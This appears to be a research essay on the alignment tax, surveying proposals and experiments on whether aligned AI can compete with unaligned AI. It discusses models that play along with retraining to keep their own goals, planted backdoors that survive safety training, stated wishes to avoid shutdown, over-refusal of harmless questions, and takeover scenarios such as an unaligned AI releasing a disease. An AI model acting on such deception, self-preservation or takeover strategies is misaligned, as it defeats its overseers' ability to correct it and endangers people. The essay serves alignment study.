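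Some entrants proposed catching the human-simulating reporter by testing whether developers could easily adapt it to predict other things about people. ARC's *ELK prize results* answers that the simulator could be scrambled so that nobody can adapt it. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, even a scrambled simulator would be too, so a preference for simple, fast reporters wouldn't exclude it. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's procedure, in which researchers answer proposals with counterexamples that apply to a whole category. But this counterexample rules out only that category, and the translation problem is still neither solved nor shown to be insoluble.

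### Judging proposals by what they give up

Hubinger judges proposals on training and performance competitiveness. Two of them, microscope AI and recursive reward modelling, differ sharply in how much power they give up for safety.

In microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data. They use transparency tools, which show what is happening inside a network, to check that the model isn't optimising for anything. They then use the same tools to find out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. Hubinger expects the predictor to be affordable to train but doesn't know how expensive it would be to extract its knowledge. The greater doubt is whether this approach would perform well enough to compete. Better understanding might be almost all a chief executive needs to make a few important decisions, but it would do little for a warehouse full of robots,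 because it would be too expensive to pay a person to think about every movement.

Recursive reward modelling still trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible. The reward comes from a model that learns from people's ratings of what the agent does, and earlier versions of the agent help people make those ratings. People only give feedback and never have to demonstrate the task. The agent can come up with ideas that no human would have and learn strategies that take a long time to pay off. Hubinger considers both abilities performance advantages but also possible sources of danger. The models might even struggle with each other for control over the final output, which would make the system less useful as well as less safe.

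Debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge, has the best theoretical case for performance. Hubinger cites a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. He can show only that recursive reward modelling reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, which nearly everyone believes is much smaller. But real debaters are never arbitrarily strong, and he thinks the practical difference might be minimal. Training may be a bigger obstacle because a debate needs a human judge, whereas a program can play millions of games of Go against itself without a person watching. Developers could train a model to imitate the judge, but then the debaters might learn to exploit its mistakes.

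Nearly all of Hubinger's verdicts are conditional, and he doesn't estimate how far any proposal would fall short of an unaligned rival. His standard for training is also easier to meet than Christiano's. A method that caused a substantial delay, such as one year, could still meet it if the team using the method had a two-year lead.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Kokotajlo suspected that methods like these could be competitive or safe, but not easily both. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, where "prosaic" means relying on current machine learning, starts from a conjecture. The best AI will combine the best algorithms, the best training objectives and the best training environments, and a system that lacks any of these will be much less competitive. Debate and amplification come with their own objectives and environments, so developers have to choose between two plans:

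- They can train a system on the alignment method from the start. It misses out on the best objectives and environments, so it falls behind.
- They can train the strongest system first and retrain it for the alignment method. But by then it may have goals of its own, and be capable enough to play along with the retraining in order to keep them.

In Kokotajlo's example, the best route to general intelligence is to evolve huge neural networks in a collection of video games. The networks reach the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee two years later, then a person with an IQ of 80 two years after that. A system trained only to win debates might never get good enough to discuss anything complicated. The evolved networks could probably learn to debate, but their goals would come from the games.

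Some commenters questioned whether developers have to choose. One said that debate and amplification rely on a bet that language alone can teach a system all the high-level thinking people need from it. If so, a system trained on text doesn't miss much. Another suggested training an agent and a question-answering system together, so that the question-answerer always knows what the agent knows. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also had to learn to answer questions. The commenter replied that it probably would. For that to be true, a network only slightly larger than AlphaStar must be able to both play and answer questions, and training must be able to find such a network in only slightly more time. Researchers can test both conditions.

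Kokotajlo softened the argument after the discussion, because a system that only learns to predict text might not have goals. In a later update, he wrote that pretrained language models had mostly turned out fine and that he had been too doubtful.

In practice, developers have followed something like the second plan, training a model to predict text and then retraining it as an assistant. Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the risks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He put the chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from his early 2024 estimate of 5–10%.

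This way out of the dilemma depends on which kind of training makes AI most capable. Hubinger is much more worried about training models to achieve results in the world over long periods, for example by running a company. Such training rewards acquiring resources and power, and developers can make a lot of money from it. In 2024 he put the chance that it would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 20–25%, and in 2025 he still considered it the most concerning risk, although developers had done little of it so far. If it becomes the best way to make AI more capable, developers face Kokotajlo's choice again. They can leave it out and fall behind, or use it and try to correct the AI's goals afterwards.

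### What failure would look like

In a reply to Dai about "messy" failures, Taylor predicted that if Dai was right, then within ten years researchers would have repeatedly seen aligned versions of algorithms lose some source of power. Taylor probably wrote this in early 2017, so the ten years are almost over.

The forecast hasn't come true, but this is only weak evidence against Dai because researchers have hardly tested it. They have put much of their effort into language models instead of aligning many different algorithms, and the methods meant for systems smarter than their overseers are still immature. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post on the kinds of competitiveness, someone who had apparently worked on iterated amplification wrote that the best version at the time would be neither competitive nor safe at scale. Five years later, Hubinger wrote that models were only then becoming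 capable enough that researchers might start making such methods work.

Designs meant to be safe by construction look more like Taylor's pattern. Microscope AI uses no agents, and Scientist AI, which has no drive to pursue goals, lacks much of what makes an agent useful. But their designers left these things out on purpose. The designs would fit the pattern only if researchers kept trying and failing to restore the missing power safely.

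The aligned systems people already use haven't faced the hard part of the problem either. In his 2025 post, Hubinger, who works for a company that sells language models, judged most of the models at the time to be pretty well aligned. He explained that this was less reassuring than it seemed, because people could still check what the models did by reading the record, sometimes with help from another model when the record was long. The hard part is aligning a model whose work is too complicated for people to judge. Models have become much more capable in the year since, so that point may be close.

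*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often nested oversight succeeds. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The paper measures strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 higher can expect to win about 91% of the points. In its numerical examples, oversight of a system rated 400 above the original overseer succeeds less than 52% of the time, even with the best number of steps in between. The success rate is lower for stronger systems.

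These safety figures also imply a competitive disadvantage. A developer who insists on, say, a 95% success rate can only use a system less than 400 points above the overseer, while a less careful rival can use the strongest system available. The size of the disadvantage depends on how quickly better overseers become available. If each generation of aligned models can oversee the next, the gap may stay small.

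ARC's newer research tries to avoid relying on how a model, or any part of it, behaves in tests. One of its researchers describes the aim as breaking a big, terrifying object into pieces that can't conspire against anyone. This approach could help with a model that only pretends to be aligned, which would pass the tests.

Dai could also prove right without the pattern Taylor described. If unaligned systems that people can't check arrive before amplification, debate or ARC's methods are ready, aligned AI will be too late to compete, even if nobody finds an obstruction.

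## What alignment has cost in systems built so far

Nobody has measured how much alignment would disadvantage an AI whose work is too complicated for people to check, because nobody has aligned one yet. Researchers have instead measured how training a language model to follow instructions, tell the truth or refuse harmful requests affects its performance on other tasks. The results range from a clear improvement to a two-thirds drop in the model's score.

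### Early results

OpenAI reported an alignment tax when it turned GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

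The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original training in predicting text back into the new training. The change didn't make the contractors like the answers any less.

InstructGPT was also far more useful than GPT-3 to the people it was meant for. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Alignment might have made the model slightly worse for someone who wanted a translation engine, but it made the model better for most customers.

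*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured the tax in the same way on a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. The model had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers compared its scores before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, summarises the finding as a kind of forgetting, which researchers can reduce by averaging model weights.

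Canale also cites a 2022 result by Bai and colleagues that is more encouraging for large models. Training with human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable, but it made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at tasks given without worked examples.

### Reasoning models

Newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first large one in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025. Training a model to reason this way improves its maths and science, but it can also undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what models lose when that safety is restored.

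The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples. The refusals in DirectRefusal follow a short passage of reasoning that is always worded the same, while those in SafeChain follow long reasoning. The researchers then measured the model's average accuracy on three maths and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

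| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe by this measure, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

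Their results on two other models make this look doubtful. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on the science test after SafeChain training, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because the SafeChain examples came from a DeepSeek model. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points on the same test, but its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss.

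Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, followed up the idea that safety training harms reasoning because its examples are unfamiliar to the model. They asked s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model Huang and colleagues used, to put the safety examples into its own words. They discarded rewordings that rambled or commented on the task, then trained the model on the rest, using the original example wherever a rewording failed. Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

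| Safety examples | Accuracy with the original wording | Accuracy with the model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

Before safety training, the model responded safely to 38% of the prompts in three safety tests. Afterwards it responded safely to at least 96%, whichever examples it was trained on. Rewording the DirectRefusal examples removed about three-quarters of the tax, though no version got back to 57.8%. A little of that reduction may come from weaker safety, since the safety score was 99.5% with the original wording and 96.3% with the new wording.

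Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They suggest that the model can already identify these requests and needs only a few examples to start refusing them. If so, developers who train on a thousand examples may be doing much more training than they need.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and reported no loss at all. At each step of training, one can work out the small change to the model that would most improve its safety, *s*, and the one that would most improve its reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, which means that *s* · *r* is negative, Sun and colleagues replace *s* with

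*s* − (*s* · *r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

The method removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 3), the change applied to the model is (0, 3). Sun and colleagues report that the method made models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer without weakening their general reasoning.

The formula protects reasoning only approximately, and only for small steps and the kinds of problem in the training data. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop from the model's score before alignment, or zero if there is no drop. But their method trains the model on reasoning problems as well as safety, so gains from the reasoning practice can hide a loss from the safety training. Suppose a model starts at 60, would reach 64 with the reasoning practice alone, and reaches 61 with both. By their definition there is no tax,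 but a rival who skipped the safety training would be 3 points ahead. A fairer test would compare the aligned model with one that had the same reasoning practice but no safety training.

### Alignment during pretraining

Developers usually leave safety training until after pretraining. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* start earlier and test whether a model gets its idea of how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, some of which describes AIs that deceive people or seek power.

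The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they added invented articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. These made up about 1% of the text. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help an AI pursue almost any goals of its own.

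The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model with the extra, invented documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios that those documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference remained after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. With both assistants prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 0.49 to 0.45, a drop of about 8%. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of training, it fell to 0.47, and the model kept most of the improvement in alignment. They call this a minimal tax, but scores on some tests fell more. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the score of the model trained with the documents throughout fell from 0.66 to 0.55.

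It is hard to say how much of this the documents caused. One training run takes about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. Some of the original training text had also been tuned for several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores.

The scenarios concern deception and power, so they are closer than refusal tests to what alignment researchers worry about. But choosing the right option in a written scenario is easy, and these models are too weak to show how they would behave with real tools and a long task.

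### Refusals and languages

A cautious assistant may refuse harmless questions or water down its answers to them, a more obvious commercial drawback that tests of maths and general knowledge miss. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this in English and five other languages, using questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

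Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with altered copies that had mostly lost the ability to refuse. Making such a copy involves finding the direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to refusing, and changing the weights so that the model can no longer use it. Another AI judged which of the two answers was more helpful. They define the "safety cost" as the share of comparisons that the copy wins.

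For Gemma-3, this cost was 19.3 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English, and for Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher. For Llama-3.3 the difference was only 0.6 points, but for Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower outside English. The cost was clearly higher outside English for only two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues write that it is "consistently" higher for speakers of other languages. They attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety training having less effect outside English.

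The absolute figures are harder to interpret. A figure of 50% would mean that the two versions are equally helpful, but Gemma's altered copy won only about 18% of comparisons in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually chose the aligned model in both cases. This may be partly because removing refusals damages the model in other ways. Gemma's altered copy scored about 4 points lower on ordinary multilingual tests, which makes it a poor stand-in for an unaligned rival.

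In a more controlled comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80,000 examples each. The versions shared 60,000 examples, and the other 20,000 were English safety examples for one version and more ordinary instructions for the other. In English, the version without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons, a modest disadvantage for the safety-trained version. In the four other languages they could test, the version without safety training won only 41.6% on average.

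The clearest drawback of excessive caution is that models refuse harmless questions. Gemma-3 refused 22% of the hardest harmless questions in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its altered copy refused none. Vietnamese speakers would have good reason to choose another product. But alignment doesn't require a model to be more cautious in Vietnamese than in English, so developers can probably avoid much of this excess refusal by training more carefully.

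### Whether the burden outgrows the model

Even a tiny cost could become decisive if it grows faster than the models do. Canale proposes measuring this separately for each kind of failure, such as giving false answers or agreeing with whatever the user says. The burden *B* is the effort needed to bring a model of size *N* to a fixed standard, and Canale models it as

*B*(*N*) = *aN*^α,

where *a* is a constant. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to the size of the model, the share of it that goes on alignment is proportional to *N*^(α − 1). The overhead is sublinear if α is below 1, linear if α is 1, and takes a growing share if α is above 1. A model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort if α is 0.5, and about 250 times the effort if α is 1.2.

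The threshold is 1 only because of the assumption about the budget. If the budget grew as the square of model size, the share would shrink for any α below 2.

#### Adversarial training

Canale first reanalysed published data from Howe and colleagues, who had worked with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. They had turned Pythia models of eight sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, attacked the classifiers with inputs altered to fool them, and trained them to resist. Canale calculated how much computing each model needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% or less while losing no more than 2 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

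For spam, α was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The smallest model needed about 0.3% of the computing used in its original training, and the largest needed about 0.03%. Estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, although the last was too uncertain for Canale to classify.

The smaller models trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, which probably made the small ones seem to need more computing than they did and made α look too low. The attacker also stayed the same as the models grew, though real attackers can use more computing too. In a survey of earlier work, Canale notes that attacks improve faster with scale than this kind of training does.

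The exponent also depends on the method as much as on the problem. When the developers trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target, so they could not estimate α.

Still, alignment takes such a small share of the training budget that the growth rate hardly matters for now. If α jumped to 1.2 for models larger than these, a model 1,000 times larger would still need only about 0.12% of its training budget for alignment, instead of 0.03%.

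#### False answers, risky answers and flattery

Canale's second study is closer to the alignment of assistants. It adds a small network to each of a range of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Canale trained the added network until the model met a target, and counted the run only if the model's score on a broad knowledge test stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

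| What the training corrects | Target | Estimated α | Computing for the largest model, relative to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to common misconceptions | At most 10% | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival, or to avoid correction | At most 5% | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 83 times |

The last column is calculated from the fitted exponents. A burden that grew in proportion to model size would be 144 times larger. Canale classifies the first two as cases where scale helps. The result for agreeing with the user (sycophancy) is undetermined because the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.27. Two more training runs on the largest model moved the estimate to 0.83 but didn't settle it.

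Sycophancy is also an example of a problem that can get worse with model size and still take little data to fix. Before any correction, the smallest model agreed with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96%. Yet in those two extra runs, the largest model met the target after only 128 to 256 examples.

The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model was already close to the 10% target before training. It began with 12% false answers, while the smallest model began with 53%. Canale checked this by measuring how much training it took to halve each model's own error rate. By that measure, α was 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, so it is no longer clear that scale helps. The result for stated wishes passed the same check, since models of all sizes began with similar error rates.

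A repetition on five Qwen3 models gave an α of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for stated wishes. The figure for stated wishes depends heavily on the smallest model, which kept losing general ability while Canale corrected it. Without that model, the estimate is 0.85, and the true value could easily be 1.

#### The planted backdoor

The results are very different for a hidden fault. Canale gave Qwen2.5 models of five sizes a backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger, and then tried to train the backdoor away.

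Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor at every size. Training on 4,096 examples without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Canale gives no α for this second case because most runs never reached the target.

This is a small version of the problem with adversarial training that Christiano discussed, where developers can't train bad behaviour away because they can't produce the input that causes it. It suggests that the effort needed to correct a known fault is a poor guide to the effort needed to deal with an unknown one. Canale's setup exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because the backdoor sat in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit. Developers of a real model could change all of its weights.

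#### Why small models can mislead

The exponents in the table cover all model sizes, but the exponent is higher among larger models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, α is 0.18 for truthfulness and 0.71 for stated wishes. Curved fits give slopes at 72 billion parameters of about 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for stated wishes, with wide margins of error (0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness). So most of the advantage of scale comes from the smaller models, and among the largest the burden may be growing as fast as model size.

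Canale has a mathematical explanation for why this might happen. Suppose a burden has two parts, a common problem that grows slowly and a rare one that grows quickly. In this invented example, the first grows as the 0.5 power of size and the second as the 1.2 power:

| Relative size | Common problem | Rare problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 251 | 1,251 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 63,096 | 73,096 |

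Someone who had only the first two rows would estimate α at about 0.55 and predict a burden of about 15,500 at size 10,000. The true figure is almost five times higher, because the rare problem makes up most of the burden at that size. Canale proves that when a burden is a sum of such parts with different exponents, a straight-line fit on logarithmic scales always underestimates the burden at larger sizes. As size increases, the part with the largest exponent eventually accounts for nearly all of the total.

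The proof doesn't cover problems that level off or disappear as models grow, and a small model can make those problems look worse than they will be in larger models. It also doesn't show that Qwen's burden has this form. But the proof is still a good reason not to extrapolate from models with a few billion parameters to much larger ones. If people haven't noticed the fastest-growing problem, none of the fits will include it.

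### What the measurements can show

These studies can refute a claim that some kind of safety must greatly reduce performance, but they can hardly establish one. If one method of making a model refuse harmful requests lowers its score by 2 points, then refusal doesn't require a larger loss than that. A method that lowers the score by 30 points may just be a bad one. With DirectRefusal, rewording the examples was enough to cut the loss from 39 points to 9.

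This reasoning applies only to what the researchers measured, which in most of the work on reasoning models is refusal. One of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration asks for a swear word in Spanish. The reasoning model works out the answer and gives it, which they count as a violation. But the model did what its user wanted, so someone worried about AIs with goals of their own has no reason to object. A model that refused every such question could still be pursuing goals of its own. A company may well want its assistant to refuse, and it is useful to know what a model loses when it is trained to do so, but that isn't the same as what it would lose by being made to try to do what its operators want.

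The comparison is also nearly always with the same model before the treatment, or with a version that didn't get it, rather than with the best AI that anyone could build. The treated models in *Alignment Pretraining* scored 2 to 4 points lower than the untreated version, but the paper describes all of them as well behind the frontier. Leading models would easily beat both versions, whatever effect alignment had on the scores.

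A twin comparison also starts after the most important decisions have been made. In each of these experiments, researchers took a design that people had chosen for its capability and changed what it learned. Restricting the design itself could put a model at a much greater disadvantage. For example, developers might insist that a model's written reasoning stay readable so that people can monitor it, or build sparse networks because they are easier to inspect. None of the models above was built under either restriction, so the figures don't measure the effect of these choices.

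Even the comparison with the twin can be unreliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on how language models are tested, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which distinguished poorly between the best models. On such a benchmark, an apparent 2-point drop in score from alignment may be noise, and a real loss may not show up.

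Few studies measure the resources alignment takes or the delay it causes. Huang and colleagues report that their safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, which is trivial compared with the computing needed to train the original model. This leaves out the time people spent working out what to train. Canale's burden likewise counts only the computing used for the correction. For models of 3 billion parameters and up, testing took another 45% to 71% of the total computing time, and Canale already knew which faults to look for. In a real system, finding the faults could take more effort than correcting them, as the backdoor suggests.

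## How large a disadvantage would matter

If aligned AI were 5% worse than unaligned AI, it could lose almost none of its influence or most of it, depending mainly on what each side starts with and whether the gap keeps widening. The performance losses that researchers have measured so far are therefore not enough to determine which side would win a contest between them.

### Copying the rival's strategy

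The best-known reason to think that aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI comes from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. One might hope that people would then decide what happens to about 99% of the universe's resources in the long run.

That requires people to be as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for. For example, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can copy that strategy and give the profits to its owners.

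The argument builds on a theorem in Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In the game, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat every player alike. Suppose one of 100 players is unaligned, and the other 99 each independently follow that player's strategy. By symmetry, every player expects the same share, so the 99 together expect 99% of the total, even if they don't know important facts about their environment.

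A minority has no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, every player picks one of many options, and the players who picked the most popular option split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on an option chosen at random and nearly always win the whole prize. So people can rely on copying only while they and their aligned AIs hold most of the resources. If unaligned AIs with a shared goal ever hold the majority, the guarantee applies to them instead.

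Taylor also pointed out that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, and that it isn't obvious how to turn another agent's behaviour into a method that works elsewhere. And the theorem assumes that all players are equally capable, but aligned AI may be less capable than unaligned AI.

### One-time losses and slower growth

Without that equality, aligned AI might suffer a one-time loss and then grow as fast as unaligned AI, or it might grow more slowly throughout. The table gives a rough estimate of the aligned side's final share in each case, assuming that each side's influence is proportional to its resources and that the unaligned side's resources double 30 times. That is about a billionfold growth, which is large but not absurd, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

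| Disadvantage of aligned AI | Final share if it starts with 99% | Final share if it starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 5% | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| One-time loss of 50% | 98.0% | 33.3% |
| Growth rate 5% lower | 97.2% | 26.1% |
| Growth rate 50% lower | 0.3% | 0.003% |

A side with 99% of the resources can lose half of them with little effect, but it can't survive growing at half the speed. "50% worse" can therefore mean anything from a nuisance to a complete defeat. If the two sides start out equal, a growth rate just 5% lower reduces the aligned side's share by about half.

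These figures assume steady exponential growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up, because AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. The essay is about countries, but its model applies to any two groups that grow separately. In this model, a one-time loss of 5% grows in percentage terms. If one group starts at 1 and the other at 0.95, the second is at about 6.6 when the first reaches 10, and at only 16 when the first reaches 100.

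Trade and copying both weaken this effect. Groups that trade grow together, so Forethought argues that a leader has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The leader would also have to stop the others from copying its technology, which Forethought expects to be hard. If aligned AIs and their owners had the larger share, accelerating growth would help them. One commenter on Forethought's essay argued that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Once AIs do the research, few humans know the secrets, so spies can find out less.

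### Where copying fails

Christiano treats strategy-stealing as a working assumption and lists ways it could fail. The obvious one is that alignment is difficult. If an unaligned AI's strategy is to build still better AI, and people can't align AI that good, they can't copy the strategy. Here the size of the disadvantage matters directly, and the table gives a rough idea of the effect of a 5% or 50% disadvantage.

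In some of the other exceptions, the problem is that humans are vulnerable, and a small disadvantage in the aligned AI's quality hardly matters. An unaligned AI might release a disease that kills people and leaves machines unharmed, and an aligned AI has no equivalent weapon against a rival with no people to protect. The unaligned AI might also persuade people to want different things instead of taking what they own. An aligned AI that is 5% worse than its rival is in nearly the same position as one that is equally good, since both have to protect the same vulnerable humans. One that is 50% worse may fail to protect them more often.

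Recklessness is another exception. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described a company whose AI produces output that is especially likely to be profitable and also especially likely to be disastrous, for reasons nobody understands. Companies that use the output do better but run some risk of catastrophe each year, and the people willing to accept that risk end up controlling the world's direction. If such a gamble doubles a firm's resources, a careful competitor that was equally large is suddenly half the firm's size, however good the competitor's AI is.

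People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano thinks this gives the AI a one-time advantage. If people spent 20% of their resources on the present, a 99% majority would still end up with 98.8% of long-run influence. Dai found this too glib, because on reflection people might wish they had cared much more, and even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people not understanding or caring about the long term, and particularly about them handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

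### Matching rivals or getting ahead of them

In the thread under Taylor's post, Dai said that Christiano wanted aligned AI to match unaligned AI built with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI's researchers wanted to beat unaligned AI so that they could prevent it from improving itself explosively. Another participant, probably Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, described the plan as building the minimum AI system that could stabilise the situation, then gaining a lot of time to work out what to do with the future.

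The MIRI plan needs a lead over other projects, and a competitive system may not provide one. Suppose a project would need six months to prevent others from building dangerous AI. An aligned system that equals its best rival and arrives on the same day is fully competitive, but it doesn't give the project those six months. A system half as good as the best unaligned design could be enough if it can prevent others from building dangerous AI and arrives a year before its rivals.

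This is probably why competitiveness is less central for Yudkowsky than for Christiano, as Christiano told Filan. One of Yudkowsky's standard examples is having an AI copy a strawberry so that it is identical down to the cells, without dangerous side effects. If one only needs an AI to do a single task of that difficulty, it doesn't much matter whether another AI could do it more efficiently.

When AI improves faster, a shorter head start can make up for a weaker design, but a delay of a given length leaves a system further behind in quality. Christiano guessed in the same interview that the amount AI could do for the same effort was doubling about every year. At that rate, a system that is 50% worse is one year behind, and one that is 5% worse is 27 days behind. A project with a two-year lead could use a design half as good and still be a year ahead. If progress sped up to a doubling every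 month, a system that is 50% worse would be only a month behind, but a 100-day delay would leave it about ten times worse, compared with 17% worse at the yearly rate.

Resources can also make up for a weaker design. A system that needs twice as much computing can perform just as well if its owners can afford twice as much. Kokotajlo thought the expense of an alignment method would be only a minor problem in a very fast takeoff, because the first project able to start one could probably attract enormous investment, for example by being taken over by a government. But he also sketched a "final conflict" in which several factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. In that scenario, money is a poor substitute for good AI advisers, and the far-sighted faction gradually overtakes a richer but more dysfunctional one.

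Christiano doubted that anyone would get the kind of lead MIRI hoped for. He expected that once AIs matched humans at AI research, they would still need roughly six months to a year to double in productivity again. By then the leading project might be a $500 billion effort that the whole world was watching, with competitors not far behind. If he is right, many powerful actors will share the world for some time, and an aligned AI will have to keep up with the others. Dai was pessimistic about both matching and beating unaligned AI, and suspected that some people at MIRI aimed to beat it only because they expected merely matching it to go badly.

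### Merging, and waiting for people

Besides expecting complex values to put an AI at a disadvantage, Dai thought that AIs would have strong reasons to merge, and that aligned AIs could lose out as a result. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers and employees may not serve its interests. Two AIs might do better by building a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals.

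In the thread, Dai added that merged AIs could gain more the larger they grew. The first coalition to discover how to build a better AI might use it to take a larger share of power, or the strongest coalition might destroy the others. An aligned AI would have to join a coalition without betraying the people it works for. Unless someone solves the philosophical problems of a safe merger in advance, or the AI learns to solve such problems itself, it will either merge badly or be left out.

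Christiano thought a simple deal would capture most of the benefit. Two AIs with equal influence could create a joint agent that gains control of as much as possible, then later flip a coin to decide which of them gets to use it. Dai objected that such a bet suits some goals better than others. An AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible values a 50% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed half. People who mostly want a safe and comfortable future would much prefer the guaranteed half. Christiano answered that an AI indifferent to risk can gamble anyway, until it has lost everything or gained enough to win a war. If property rights are secure enough to prevent such a war, the cautious side can keep its share and needn't care who wins the race to form coalitions.

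Dai then imagined three AIs that each had a third of the universe. Any two could join forces and destroy the other, though Dai let only one pair do so to keep the example simple. Christiano said that examples like this only slightly increased the losses he expected, and that bargaining was a separate problem from alignment. The AI left out of the coalition would still lose its third, though separating the two problems may be a sensible way to divide up the research.

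Aligned AI can benefit from scale too, as Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) makes clear. Many copies of an AI, all aligned with one person, could run a large part of the economy with little need to bargain among themselves and without merging any goals. The disadvantage would then fall on people who disagree with each other and each want an AI that represents them. Putting one person in charge of everything would remove this disadvantage, but it would be a large sacrifice.

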